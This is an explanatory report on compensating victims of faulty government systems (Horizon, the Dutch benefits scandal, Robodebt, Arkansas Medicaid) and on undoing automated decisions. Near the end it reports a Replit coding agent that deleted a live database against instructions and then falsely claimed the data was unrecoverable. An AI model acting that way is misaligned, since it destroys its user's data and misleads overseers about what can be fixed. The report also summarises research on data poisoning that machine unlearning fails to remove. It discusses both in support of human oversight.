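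Supporters replied that courts deserve deference because they have heard the evidence, but in these cases prosecutors had not disclosed evidence about the bugs. Individual appeals had also not helped most of the convicted, including people who had died or were too frightened to apply. The Act is limited to one computer system, a fixed period and a short list of offences, so it gives ministers no general power to quash convictions.

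This answer is convincing for Horizon but not for future cases, because a parliament that has made one narrow exception can make another. Parliament could instead have ordered the Court of Appeal to presume these convictions unsafe unless the prosecutor proved otherwise. Judges would still have made every decision, but somebody would have had to bring hundreds of cases before them. In deference to the courts, the Act leaves out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered, so a postmaster who appealed early and lost may be worse off than one who never appealed.

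### Paying the postmasters

By 30 September 2026, the Horizon schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people and settled 87 per cent of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The breakdown below comes from the government release *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

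| Scheme | Who it is for | Claims received | Claims settled | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People who had to cover false shortfalls | 14,609 | 12,260 | £1,026m |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | Members of the group that sued, if never convicted | 486 | 457 | £235m |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People with quashed convictions | 535 | 505 | £319m |

A closed scheme for convictions that courts had overturned paid another £68 million, and an appeals scheme for shortfall claims had paid £17 million.

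Most people in the Shortfall Scheme have accepted a fixed £75,000 payment. More than 9,300 claimants have received about £704 million this way. The business committee found that the Post Office took 143 days on average to issue a fixed offer, against a target of 30. Full assessments averaged 450 days.

The backlog has shrunk very little. At the end of January 2026, 2,434 people were still waiting for full redress, and the July figures show about 2,400 unsettled claims. A comparison with *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 January 2026* (2026) shows that total payments rose from £1,444 million to £1,666 million over those six months, but new eligible claims kept replacing settled ones. In July the Shortfall Scheme recorded 413 more claims and made 348 more offers, so the queue for a first offer grew by 65, to 1,326.

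MPs want every shortfall claim settled by the end of 2026. The government has told them that some claims may take longer because they are very complex, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

Official targets cover only part of the wait because they count only the time after a claimant has submitted a full claim. The government aims to make 90 per cent of first offers within 40 working days of that point in the schemes it runs itself, and by July it had come close to this target or exceeded it in all three. In the appeals scheme, 527 applicants had passed the eligibility check but only 120 had submitted everything needed. The others may spend months collecting accounts, medical reports and legal advice before the 40 days begin.

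Some claimants have no records to collect. Sir Gary Hickinbottom, a senior lawyer the government appointed to advise on the scheme, reviewed fixed-sum claims with no ready evidence of a shortfall. Ministers accepted his recommendations in May 2026. Claimants must still show that a Horizon shortfall more likely than not occurred, but the Post Office must search for evidence in stages, and claimants will sometimes need less evidence than in other settings, according to the Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters*. In October the government added an independent review for people refused a fixed sum for lack of evidence.

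The convictions scheme will close to new claims on 31 July 2027. The government set the date to finish the work, but the deadline may shut out people who still cannot bring themselves to open the letters.

### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch operation began with a quick test, based partly on data analysis, that decided whether a parent should receive €30,000 straight away. A ministerial letter on the political information site 1848 describes some of its rules. A parent qualified, for example, if officials had accused them of intent or gross negligence and had reclaimed at least €1,500 for any one year. Parents who had received a penalty fine or a criminal conviction over the allowance skipped the quick test and went to a full assessment.

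The government has completed a full assessment for everyone. Recognised victims get back the allowance they were wrongly made to repay and compensation for material and emotional harm, and receive at least €30,000 in total. They also get help with their debts, support from their municipality and free legal aid, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*. The average payment after the full assessment is just over €40,000. About 7,400 parents had objections pending when the government announced that the assessments were complete.

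These sums may not cover the loss of a house, a job or a person's health. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied for additional compensation, and the government expected about 26,000 in total. Those who wanted an individual calculation went to the Committee for Actual Damage (CWS in Dutch), whose queue grew to about 9,000.

### A queue of fifteen years

The government estimated that the CWS would need another 15 years to help the people in its queue, or about 600 cases a year. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July, gave a range of 10 to 20 years, or 900 to 450 cases a year. To clear the queue in two years, the committee would have had to handle 4,500 cases a year, more than seven times the pace implied by the 15-year estimate.

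Dutch courts can order an agency to pay a penalty when it misses a deadline for a decision, but in June 2026 the Council of State, a supreme administrative court, concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. A penalty may speed up an agency that is neglecting its work, but it doesn't give an understaffed agency more trained assessors.

The ministry instead invited people in the queue to choose between two routes that pay fixed amounts for each kind of loss. Through the first, an online service called MijnHerstel, parents list their own losses and can receive an offer within a month. Through the second, a foundation called SGH listens to their story and then works out the damage, which takes about three months. The CWS stopped taking new cases in February 2026, and from September parents who had made no choice went to MijnHerstel by default.

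Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that four in five parents choose SGH although it is slower. Perhaps they want someone to hear what happened to them, or expect a better result from a conversation than from a form. Their preference has created another queue. SGH had about 7,250 requests in July and was settling about 300 a month in September. At that rate, it would need two years to settle them all. To give everyone a proposal by the government's target date, the end of 2027, it would have to settle at least 675 a month. For about 1,000 people who signed up, nothing further has happened.

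Repeated improvements have also slowed the operation. In an earlier letter dated 17 March, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that some victims had waited because they expected a better route to appear. The ministry has therefore promised not to change the routes again.

### Flat payments or individual assessment

A flat payment saves time because nobody has to measure each loss, but it gives almost everyone the wrong amount. Suppose five people have lost €5,000, €10,000, €20,000, €40,000 and €125,000. If each receives the average loss of €40,000, the total of €200,000 is right, but the three with the smallest losses get €85,000 too much between them and the one with the largest gets €85,000 too little.

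A government can avoid underpaying anyone by letting people choose between the flat sum and an individual assessment. The first four claimants would take €40,000 and the fifth would ask for an assessment. If the assessment is accurate, nobody is underpaid and the total rises to €285,000. The government pays the extra €85,000 to assess one file instead of five. This may be good value if assessments are slow and the claimants are old or in debt.

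The Australian scheme can't work quite this way, because its total is fixed. Any dollar it overpays to one claimant comes from the others. The British and Dutch schemes have no such limit, so taxpayers bear the cost of a generous flat sum.

Assessing claims costs money too. By the end of June 2026, the administrators of the Horizon schemes had spent £126.1 million on lawyers, not counting the claimants' own, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). These legal costs equalled 9 per cent of the redress paid in the Shortfall Scheme, where most claimants took the flat sum, and 26 per cent in the closed scheme for overturned convictions, partly because the smaller scheme spread its set-up costs over a few claims, many of them complicated.

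A formula is a cheaper way to adjust payments to people's losses. According to Nextens, a tax information service, the Dutch government accepted one in 2019, before the €30,000 minimum. Parents would get back the allowance, plus 25 per cent for material harm and €500 for every half-year of delay, with the delay payment capped at the amount of the allowance. A parent who had wrongly repaid €4,000 and waited five years would have received €9,000. The later minimum more than tripled that amount. It was generous to people with small losses, but it also gave people with weak claims a good reason to apply.

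Flat schemes can also require less proof. In the two Dutch routes, a parent has to show that a loss plausibly occurred, sometimes only by explaining what happened, and the benefits scandal is generally presumed to have caused it. This presumption doesn't cover parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year for only one or two years unless, for example, they were living at or below the subsistence level. In an individual calculation, every parent has to show both the cause and the amount. A parent who lost her papers along with her house may do better with the flat sum even if her real loss was larger.

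People who reject a flat offer need to know whether they could end up with less. In March the Dutch ministry warned that an individual calculation could come out below the flat offer, and that parents who chose the calculation could not then return to the offer. Suppose a mother is offered €40,000. She believes she lost €80,000, but expects that an assessor who doubts her evidence would award only €10,000. On average she gains from refusing the offer only if her chance of proving the full loss is above 43 per cent, and she would also have to wait longer. This rule keeps the queue short by deterring weak claims, but it also deters honest people who lack good records.

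Britain is trying the opposite rule. Postmasters who accepted £75,000 and think it was too low were due to get a new review from November 2026, with free legal advice and no risk of losing what they already have. Under the plans announced in May, they would need an independent person's permission to appeal. The scheme needs a filter like this because nearly everyone has a reason to ask when there is no risk. The British rule seems fairer where the institution lost the records, although it will cost more and could create a new backlog.

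### Twenty thousand disputed victims

The Dutch newspaper NRC reported on 15 June 2026 that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), NRC relied on internal documents and seven sources closely involved in assessing the claims. NRC also reported that senior officials and ministers had ignored repeated warnings, and that help for the real victims had taken longer as a result. If the figure is right, nearly half of the 43,000 awards were mistaken, at a cost of at least €600 million.

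The dispute is about the letters the tax administration was supposed to send before cutting off a parent's allowance, first to ask for missing documents and then as a reminder. If it never asked, the parent was a victim of biased treatment. When the recovery operation began in 2020, officials believed that the old letters could not be traced. The files they had examined first, which staff had handled manually, had no central register of post. Officials assumed that the mass mailings had no register either, and the systems seemed to contain only letters sent from 2017 onwards. So if a parent said that no letter had come and no copy turned up, the assessors believed the parent.

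In the summer of 2024, the recovery organisation received a specific tip that a database of letters and replies existed. Government auditors then examined how reliable it was. According to Auditdienst Rijk's *Nieuwe data non respons*, they also checked which letters and replies the database recorded for 130 parents who had received compensation for biased treatment. The auditors' assignment did not include judging whether those parents were victims.

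Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, rejected NRC's account as incorrect or incomplete. In her answers to parliament, Palmen (2026) argued that the database records that a standard letter went out, but not everything a parent did in response. Some parents handed in documents at a tax office counter, where staff did not always register them correctly. An unanswered letter was also never a ground for recognition on its own, and a parent might qualify for another reason, such as the harshness of the rules. Once the assessors had found that the administration had cut off the allowance without asking for documents, they did not look for other signs of bias.

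Her answers also contain evidence that supports NRC. The recovery organisation recognised about 34,000 parents because of biased treatment, a group large enough to include 20,000 mistaken awards. From 2007 to 2018, 87 per cent of parents replied to the letter or the reminder in the mass mailings. Palmen considers it implausible that the administration lost replies to those mailings, and has no sign that this happened on a large scale. The letters therefore probably reached many parents who later said they had received nothing. Some of them may have forgotten after ten years. This makes a substantial number of mistaken awards likely, but it does not establish that the number is 20,000.

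One court has already relied on the letter records. It found that a family who had received more than €690,000 had not been victims of biased treatment, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, which summarises an NRC report. The question arose because two of the children had sued for more money. Their lawyer called the reasoning too hasty and said an appeal was likely.

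Palmen refuses to reopen the awards. She argues that reassessing everyone would be impractical, cause great distress and break a promise made at the start. That is reasonable, because the operation was meant to restore the trust of people whom the state had falsely accused of fraud. But she also says that finding out how many awards were mistaken would require reassessing all the parents. Reassessing a random sample of 300 parents, without changing anyone's award, would give an estimate of the share of mistaken awards to within about six percentage points.

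The operation also wrongly turned parents away. Eerste Kamer (2026), a document from the Dutch senate, records that the quick first test failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted. These parents, about a third of all recognised victims, had to wait longer for their €30,000. A further 92 won recognition only after objecting to the full assessment. If NRC is right, however, the first test may have been correct to refuse some of the 14,805, whom a more trusting full assessment then accepted.

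In 2020 it was defensible to believe parents who could not prove their case. The tax administration had spent years demanding proof from them, and refusing a real victim again would have been worse than paying someone who had ignored a letter. But the government should not have kept the policy after its own staff had questioned it. It also did not record which circumstances led to each award, so it cannot now tell how many depended on a missing letter.

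### When the flat sum is too low

People with the largest losses complain that fixed sums pay too little. Joop's opinion article *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* argues that these sums treat a family trapped for two years the same as one that lived in uncertainty for sixteen. Spread over sixteen years, €30,000 is about €5 a day. The article describes parents who accepted because they were exhausted and wanted control of their lives back. It is advocacy and does not discuss the additional routes for larger losses, but exhaustion is a real reason to doubt that everyone who signs has been fully compensated.

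Payments to the postmasters who sued show how far a standard sum can fall short. Of the 457 settled claims in their scheme, only 158 ended with the flat £75,000. Subtracting those payments from the scheme's total leaves about £223 million for the other 334 members, an average of nearly £670,000 each. The postmasters who sued may have lost more than most, so this average is a poor guide to the losses of the 9,300 people who took £75,000 in the Shortfall Scheme. But it suggests that some of those 9,300 settled for far too little.

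### Harm that money did not repair

Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick took part in the Robodebt class action after their sons, who had both received Robodebt notices, died by suicide. The judge who approved the settlement thanked the mothers for what they had told the court, but no award could compensate them.

Families lost their homes and sometimes their belongings. The Joop article describes evictions in the Netherlands in which wedding and baby photographs ended up at the rubbish tip. Marriages also broke down under the strain, and later payments did not restore them. The British government is setting up a separate scheme for postmasters' relatives, which is expected to start processing claims early in 2027. The government also offers meetings and other forms of restorative justice to those who want them.

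The children whom Dutch authorities took into care present a different problem, because some of that harm may be continuing. Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck's daughters, aged 12 and 13, only recently came home from a foster family, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). The government had promised to review the files of all the children removed from affected families, but EenVandaag reported in September 2026 that the review would not go ahead for the time being. If a child is still in care because of a debt that never existed, a review could lead to the child's return home, which compensation cannot do.

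## Withdrawing a system and undoing effects that have spread

Besides compensating people for past harm, the institution has to stop using the faulty system, which can be difficult if nothing is ready to replace it. By then, other organisations may have copied the system's wrong results into their own files, where the errors keep affecting people after the institution corrects its records.

### Arkansas had nothing to go back to

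Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for home care for people whose disabilities are severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of care to award. In January 2016 the state merged two older programmes into ARChoices and replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm. The algorithm used fixed rules rather than machine learning to sort people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. Most could now get fewer than 40 hours a week. The older programmes had allowed up to 48 or 56, according to the legal aid group quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

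Seven recipients sued in January 2017. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, a county judge ruled in May 2018 that the state had not given proper public notice of the change, and barred it from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the rule correctly. The state could therefore lawfully have brought back the same algorithm after a proper consultation.

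Legal Aid of Arkansas, which had brought the case, said that nurses could go back to using their judgement. A federal official replied in June that the federal government had approved only the algorithm and would not approve "professional discretion". The federal government normally paid about 70 per cent of the programme's cost and could withhold the money. Legal Aid's lawyer disputed the official's answer, pointing out that no federal regulation required an algorithm. Meanwhile, 870 applications and 1,360 annual assessments were waiting.

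The department had already tried to restore the algorithm through an emergency rule. The judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By then the algorithm was no longer in use. An official told legislators that one reason was that the software supplier did not want to continue after 1 January 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Proposal to cut aid for elderly, disabled pulled*.

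Its replacement did not give people their old hours back. Under the new rules, described in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *In-home care changes OK'd by lawmakers*, assessors estimated how many minutes of help a person needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The state also capped the cost of care at $30,000, $20,000 or $5,000 a year, depending on the person's needs. Legal Aid's lawyer said the caps would leave many people with too little care.

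The department later also moved eligibility decisions away from its own staff. Within the year it was reviewing every denial made since the change, according to the Arkansas Senate's *DHS to Review Denials of Assisted Living Services*.

### How institutions come to abandon a system

The Arkansas dispute is one of 40 campaigns against algorithms that Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) examined in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. Institutions had abandoned 24 of the systems, at least in some places. This success rate is not typical, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation.

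Most of these institutions gave up their systems by choice. Usually somebody discovered the system or the harm it did, critics gathered and publicised evidence, and the institution argued with them before deciding whether to repair the system or drop it. Press coverage could make this much faster. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department ended a four-year pilot of software that predicted child maltreatment. Court cases took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement.

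Chatbots and other stand-alone products were much easier to abandon than software that other procedures relied on. A benefits agency might use one risk score to choose which files to check, schedule home visits and decide which payments to release automatically. If it withdraws the score because the checks are unfair, it also has to find a new way to schedule visits and release payments.

Few institutions reviewed the decisions the system had already made. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not re-examine the CVs that abandoned software had rejected, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. British exam boards were an exception in 2020 with A-levels, whose results decide university places. They withdrew all the grades that a statistical formula had adjusted and used teachers' assessments instead. Schools had submitted those assessments before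 the formula ran, so the boards already had an alternative result for every student.

Abandoned products also turn up elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. The company had contracts with dozens of other American cities, and another police technology firm later bought some of its intellectual property.

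### Court orders against a system

A court can stop a system without ending the practice behind it. The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine data from different agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government never disclosed how SyRI worked, so outsiders could not tell whether it used machine learning. In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

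The government had argued that a high risk score had no automatic legal consequences. But Human Rights Watch (2020) noted that the state kept the scores for up to two years, and people could neither learn nor challenge their own. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says the court found SyRI discriminatory. IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* gives a narrower account, in which the secrecy made it impossible to check for discrimination.

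The government did not appeal, so the ruling became final, but its immediate effects were limited, according to the same IAPP article. The ruling struck down the law on one system. The benefits agency UWV then reviewed its fraud detection, according to NL Times' *Benefits agency to review fraud detection system after privacy ruling*. Other agencies went on profiling, and a state commission has since recommended halting such profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place, NL Times reported. A separate law on pooling data in four partnerships, mainly against organised crime and money laundering, took effect in March 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024).

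The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that South Wales Police had no proper legal basis for using facial recognition. The police stopped using it and later reintroduced it in certain circumstances.

A system can also stay in use for years after a court rules against it, while the government appeals. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age people with almost no income. It now pays R370 a month (about US$23) to around 8 million people. Since 2022 the regulations have allowed only online applications. Software checks each applicant against government databases and obtains from the bank the total paid into their account that month. If the total exceeds R624, the applicant gets nothing. The legal scholar Gaffley points out that a deposit might be a loan or somebody else's money, and an opinion article in Daily Maverick gives the example of relatives'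 contributions to a funeral.

In January 2025 the North Gauteng High Court declared both checks unconstitutional. It also struck "not" from a rule that applicants "may not" submit new evidence on appeal. The campaigners who brought the case say that 99 per cent of appeals fail and that a third of the database results are wrong (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). No court has confirmed those figures, but a high failure rate would be unsurprising when applicants cannot show the reviewer where a deposit came from.

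The government had asked for about two years to fix the problems. The judge thought this was far too long for people who did not know where their next meal would come from, and ordered the government to produce plans within four months. The government appealed instead, which normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa. The Treasury told the appeal judges that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, Damons reported in *South Africa* (2026). The judges heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). Because of the appeal, the government has already had almost all the time the judge refused to give it.

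### One false flag and three later decisions

Many of the South African errors began in other institutions' records. People remained on the lists of the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme or the tax service after they had stopped receiving money, and the grant software treated these old entries as evidence of income. The judge called it "absurd" to expect applicants to correct the government's own databases.

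An error can also spread beyond the agency that made it. Suppose that in March, when the agency stops the man's housing benefit because of another man's wages, it also enters a fraud flag against him in a register that other organisations can search. By the time the agency discovers its mistake in September, he has had three more refusals.

| Later decision | How the flag affected it | Result without the flag | Records needed to establish this |
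|---|---|---|---|
| In May, a bank refuses him a loan | The flag lowers his score from 640 to 540, and the pass mark is 600 | Loan approved | The flag's reference number, his other data, and the version of the scoring system |
| In June, the tax office refuses to let him pay a bill in instalments | Its rules exclude anyone with a fraud flag | Instalments allowed | The rule and the reason for refusal |
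| In August, a letting agent refuses him a flat | He missed a credit card payment in July because he had neither the benefit nor the loan | Refused anyway, because he had also missed a payment the previous November | Every ground for refusal, with dates |

The bank and the tax office should reverse their decisions, though a loan granted in September will do little to help with bills that were due in July. The letting agent would have refused even without the flag, because it rejects anyone who has missed a payment in the past year, and its software recorded a missed payment in November as well as the one in July. If the software had stopped checking after it found July's, nobody could have established that the refusal would have happened anyway.

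The letting agent is also the hardest to find. If the register logs searches, the agency can identify the bank and the tax office, but the agent never searched the register and saw only a missed payment. The record of that payment is accurate, so the man cannot use a right to correct inaccurate data to remove it. To show that the agency's error caused the missed payment, he would have to prove that the benefit or the loan would have covered it.

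Corrections also have to start with the register, or its next update will put the flag back in the bank's file. Each copy needs a reference to its source, which engineers call provenance, so that cancelling the original can cancel the copies too. Without it, somebody has to search for the copies by hand. If three organisations receive a flag and each passes it to three more, there are 12 copies to find.

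### The duty to tell recipients

Article 19 of the GDPR addresses part of this problem by requiring an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the person the data is about asks, the organisation must also say who the recipients are. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who use their right of access can generally learn the recipients' actual identities, not just broad categories such as "advertisers".

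In the example, the agency would have to tell the bank and the tax office about the correction if it had disclosed the flag to them through the register. It would not have to tell the letting agent, because it never sent the letting agent anything. Article 19 also does not require a recipient to reconsider a decision, so the bank could delete the flag and leave the loan refused.

Institutions may not know where their own copies of data are. The Dutch tax administration kept a register of suspected fraud called FSV. When someone asked what personal data it held on them there and elsewhere, the administration argued that searching all of its roughly 970 systems would be too burdensome. The Hague District Court found that a general overview of the systems did not prove that burden, and ordered a new decision naming the systems searched, according to VATupdate's *Court ruling on access to personal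 data from tax and customs administration* (2025). But the court dismissed the claim that other registers like FSV might exist for lack of concrete evidence, which is hard for a person to provide when nobody has disclosed a register's name.

American credit law leaves more of the work to the person affected. After a credit bureau deletes a wrong entry, the person can ask it to notify employers who received the report in the past two years and others who received it in the past six months. Someone who doesn't know about this right, or discovers the error after a year, may have to contact each lender themselves.

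### Orders to delete models

An error may also end up in training data. If the bank in the example retrains its fraud model in December and still has the false flag on file, it will use the man's case as an example of fraud. One such example among 200,000 would hardly change anyone's score, but thousands could change many people's scores. If Michigan's unemployment agency had trained a model on the first fraud findings it reviewed, 93 per cent of the model's examples of fraud would have been false.

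Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos. The company had misled users about how it used the technology. In 2022 a similar order covered models built with children's data from a weight-loss app. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly matched customers with suspected shoplifters, and staff had followed or accused some of them. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models built from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

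In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepted that European authorities could also order a developer to erase unlawfully processed training data or, if that was not enough, the model itself, provided the order was proportionate.

Deletion removes the benefit of breaking the law, because the company cannot keep a product it built from data it should not have had. It doesn't help the customer whom staff accused of shoplifting, and it can make such cases harder to prove, because nobody can rerun a deleted model. A regulator could preserve the evidence by requiring the company to give a sealed copy to a court or auditor before deleting its own.

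### Machine unlearning

Developers would rather remove the effects of bad training examples than discard the whole model. The most reliable way is to train a new model from scratch without those examples, which can cost millions for a large language model. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result more cheaply.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the training data into shards, training a model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove one person's record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With 20 equal shards, this means retraining on 5 per cent of the data.

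The method saves much less when there are many records to remove. If they are spread at random over S shards, removing K of them affects, on average, this share of the shards:

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

With 20 shards and 60 false flags, the developer has to retrain 95 per cent of the shards. Sharding therefore suits occasional requests from individuals better than mass correction.

Other methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain examples. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested several in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They planted corrupted examples in the training data of image classifiers and language models, then specified exactly which examples the unlearning methods should remove. None of the methods reliably removed the effects, even with a generous computing budget. An agency correcting false flags would often be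 worse off than these researchers, since it might not know which flags were false. But ordinary errors may do less damage than examples chosen to corrupt a model.

Unlearning can also appear to work and then fail. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models that had supposedly forgotten certain texts. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each number less precisely, a routine step that makes them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent. A regulator that tested only the uncompressed models would have greatly underestimated how much of the knowledge remained.

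Most institutions that score benefit claims or loans can avoid the problem if they have kept the data and the code, because their models are usually small enough to retrain from scratch in hours. Correcting the decisions the old model has already made is harder. Suppose it scored 50,000 people, and the retrained model gives 600 of them a different result. Those 600 files need a human review, and some of the original decisions will turn out to be right.

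### Designing decisions that can be undone

Before adopting a system, an institution can prepare for all this by running the software alongside the existing process for a few months and comparing the results, without letting the software affect anyone. This costs extra because staff still decide every case, and someone has to find out which result was right when the two differ. Outsiders can run a similar test. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect their care.

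The institution can then introduce the system in stages, as HMRC did when it restarted its checks at 50 cases a week. If an agency makes 8,000 decisions a month and takes three months to find a fault, a full launch exposes 24,000 decisions to it. Starting with 5 per cent of cases exposes 1,200. But a rare fault may not show up among so few cases, and if the system works well, the other 95 per cent of people have to wait for it.

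An agency can also delay the steps that are hardest to undo. Suppose software flags 1,000 people receiving £25 a week, and the agency gives them four weeks to reply before it stops any payments. If 400 are ineligible, the agency pays them £40,000 they should not have had, though it may recover some of the money. If nine in ten of the 600 eligible people reply in time, 540 never lose a payment, at a cost of about £74 each. That seems well worth it, since a missed benefit payment can lead to missed rent and further harm. But if only 50 of the 1,000 were eligible, the delay would cost £95,000 and, at the same reply rate, protect 45 people, at more than £2,100 each. An agency therefore needs to know how often its software is wrong before it can sensibly decide how long the delay should be.

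Slow decisions can also cause serious harm, as when a hungry applicant in South Africa waits a month for approval. A reasonable compromise is to let software approve benefits quickly but require more time and checking before it takes anything away. This doesn't work for every decision, since quickly approving a loan that someone cannot afford may ruin them.

Finally, the institution needs a way to do the work without the software. It could have staff decide a random 2 per cent of cases themselves, which would keep their skills in use and provide a regular check on the software's results. But these staff would be far too few to take over in an emergency. If a nurse can complete three assessments a day, ten nurses would have needed about 15 weeks to clear the 2,230 cases waiting in Arkansas, and they could not have started because the federal government had not approved their method. An agency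 that depends on outside funding should therefore get a fallback method approved along with the software. Its contract with the supplier should require the supplier to give long notice before leaving and to hand over the data in a form that others can use.

### Undoing what AI agents do

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on their own, make this preparation more urgent. An agent processing benefit claims could stop a payment, send a letter and report suspected fraud within seconds, before anyone had looked at the case.

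In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting people check an agent's actions after it has taken them, provided the software can undo the actions or limit the damage. The software can undo an action by performing its opposite where one exists, such as restoring a deleted record. Sending an email has no opposite, so the software can limit the damage by restricting in advance what the agent may send and to whom.

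Being able to undo mistakes can also make agents more useful. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing services. If a repair makes the service worse, the system reverses it and tries something else. On two standard sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. However, a person's finances or housing can rarely be restored exactly, as a computer's settings can.

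An agent's account of what can be undone is not reliable. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live business database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite his instructions to change nothing. It then told him that the data could not be restored. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive promised to keep development databases separate from live ones.

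A benefits agency could apply the same separation to its own AI agents. The agents could prepare a day's suspensions in minutes and put them in a queue, from which only a member of staff could release them. Cancelling a mistaken suspension takes one click while it is still in the queue, but undoing it may take years once the bank, the tax office and the landlord have acted on it.

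## Tracing a failure to the people responsible

An institution can repay the money and scrap the software without finding out who let the failure happen. The people harmed usually want to know, and so should anyone deciding whether to trust the same officials with another system.

### When it is fair to blame someone

Philosophers usually set three conditions for blaming a person for a harm. She must have contributed to it, by acting or by failing to act. She must have had enough control to act differently. She must also have known what was likely to happen, or have been in a position where she should have found out. If only actual knowledge counted, an official could avoid blame by staying uninformed.

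Suppose the error over the man's housing benefit began when a payroll clerk mistyped a tax number. A manager at the agency had set the software to flag even small mismatches, because staff would phone the employer before stopping any payment. A year later, a second manager dropped the phone calls to clear a backlog, without knowing that the setting depended on them. The official who stopped the payment followed her instructions.

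All four people contributed, but the clerk could not have foreseen that a typing error would lead to a stranger losing his flat, the first manager did not control what the second did, and the official had no authority to bring back the calls. The second manager comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and the case against him depends on whether he should have asked what the calls were for.

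After three years, every part of that case is harder to prove. The second manager may not remember what he knew, and he may have held the post for only a few months while a colleague was on leave. Investigators who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. If the agency has since replaced the software, nobody can test whether a phone call would have prevented the error.

The Robodebt investigations ran into this problem. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that officials often had not made or kept records of important conversations, so investigators could not check some of what the officials said. Former officials struggled to get documents for their defence. After the royal commission ended, the government shut down the commission's evidence database, apart from the material on the public website.

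### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to examine each person's own contribution and excuses rather than blame whoever is at the top or everyone involved. He objected that blaming whoever is at the top punishes leaders for things they could not have known and clears their subordinates, while blaming everyone fails to distinguish the official who hid a warning from the one who wrote it.

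People who stayed silent often say that objecting would have made no difference. This can be a weak excuse even when it is true. Suppose ten officials doubt that a debt scheme is legal, but all stay silent. If one objection would have made the minister stop the scheme, any of them could have prevented the harm. If it would have taken three, no single objection would have changed anything, but each official could still have asked two colleagues what they thought. Blame also does not shrink as more people share it, so two managers who ignore the same warning may both be fully to blame.

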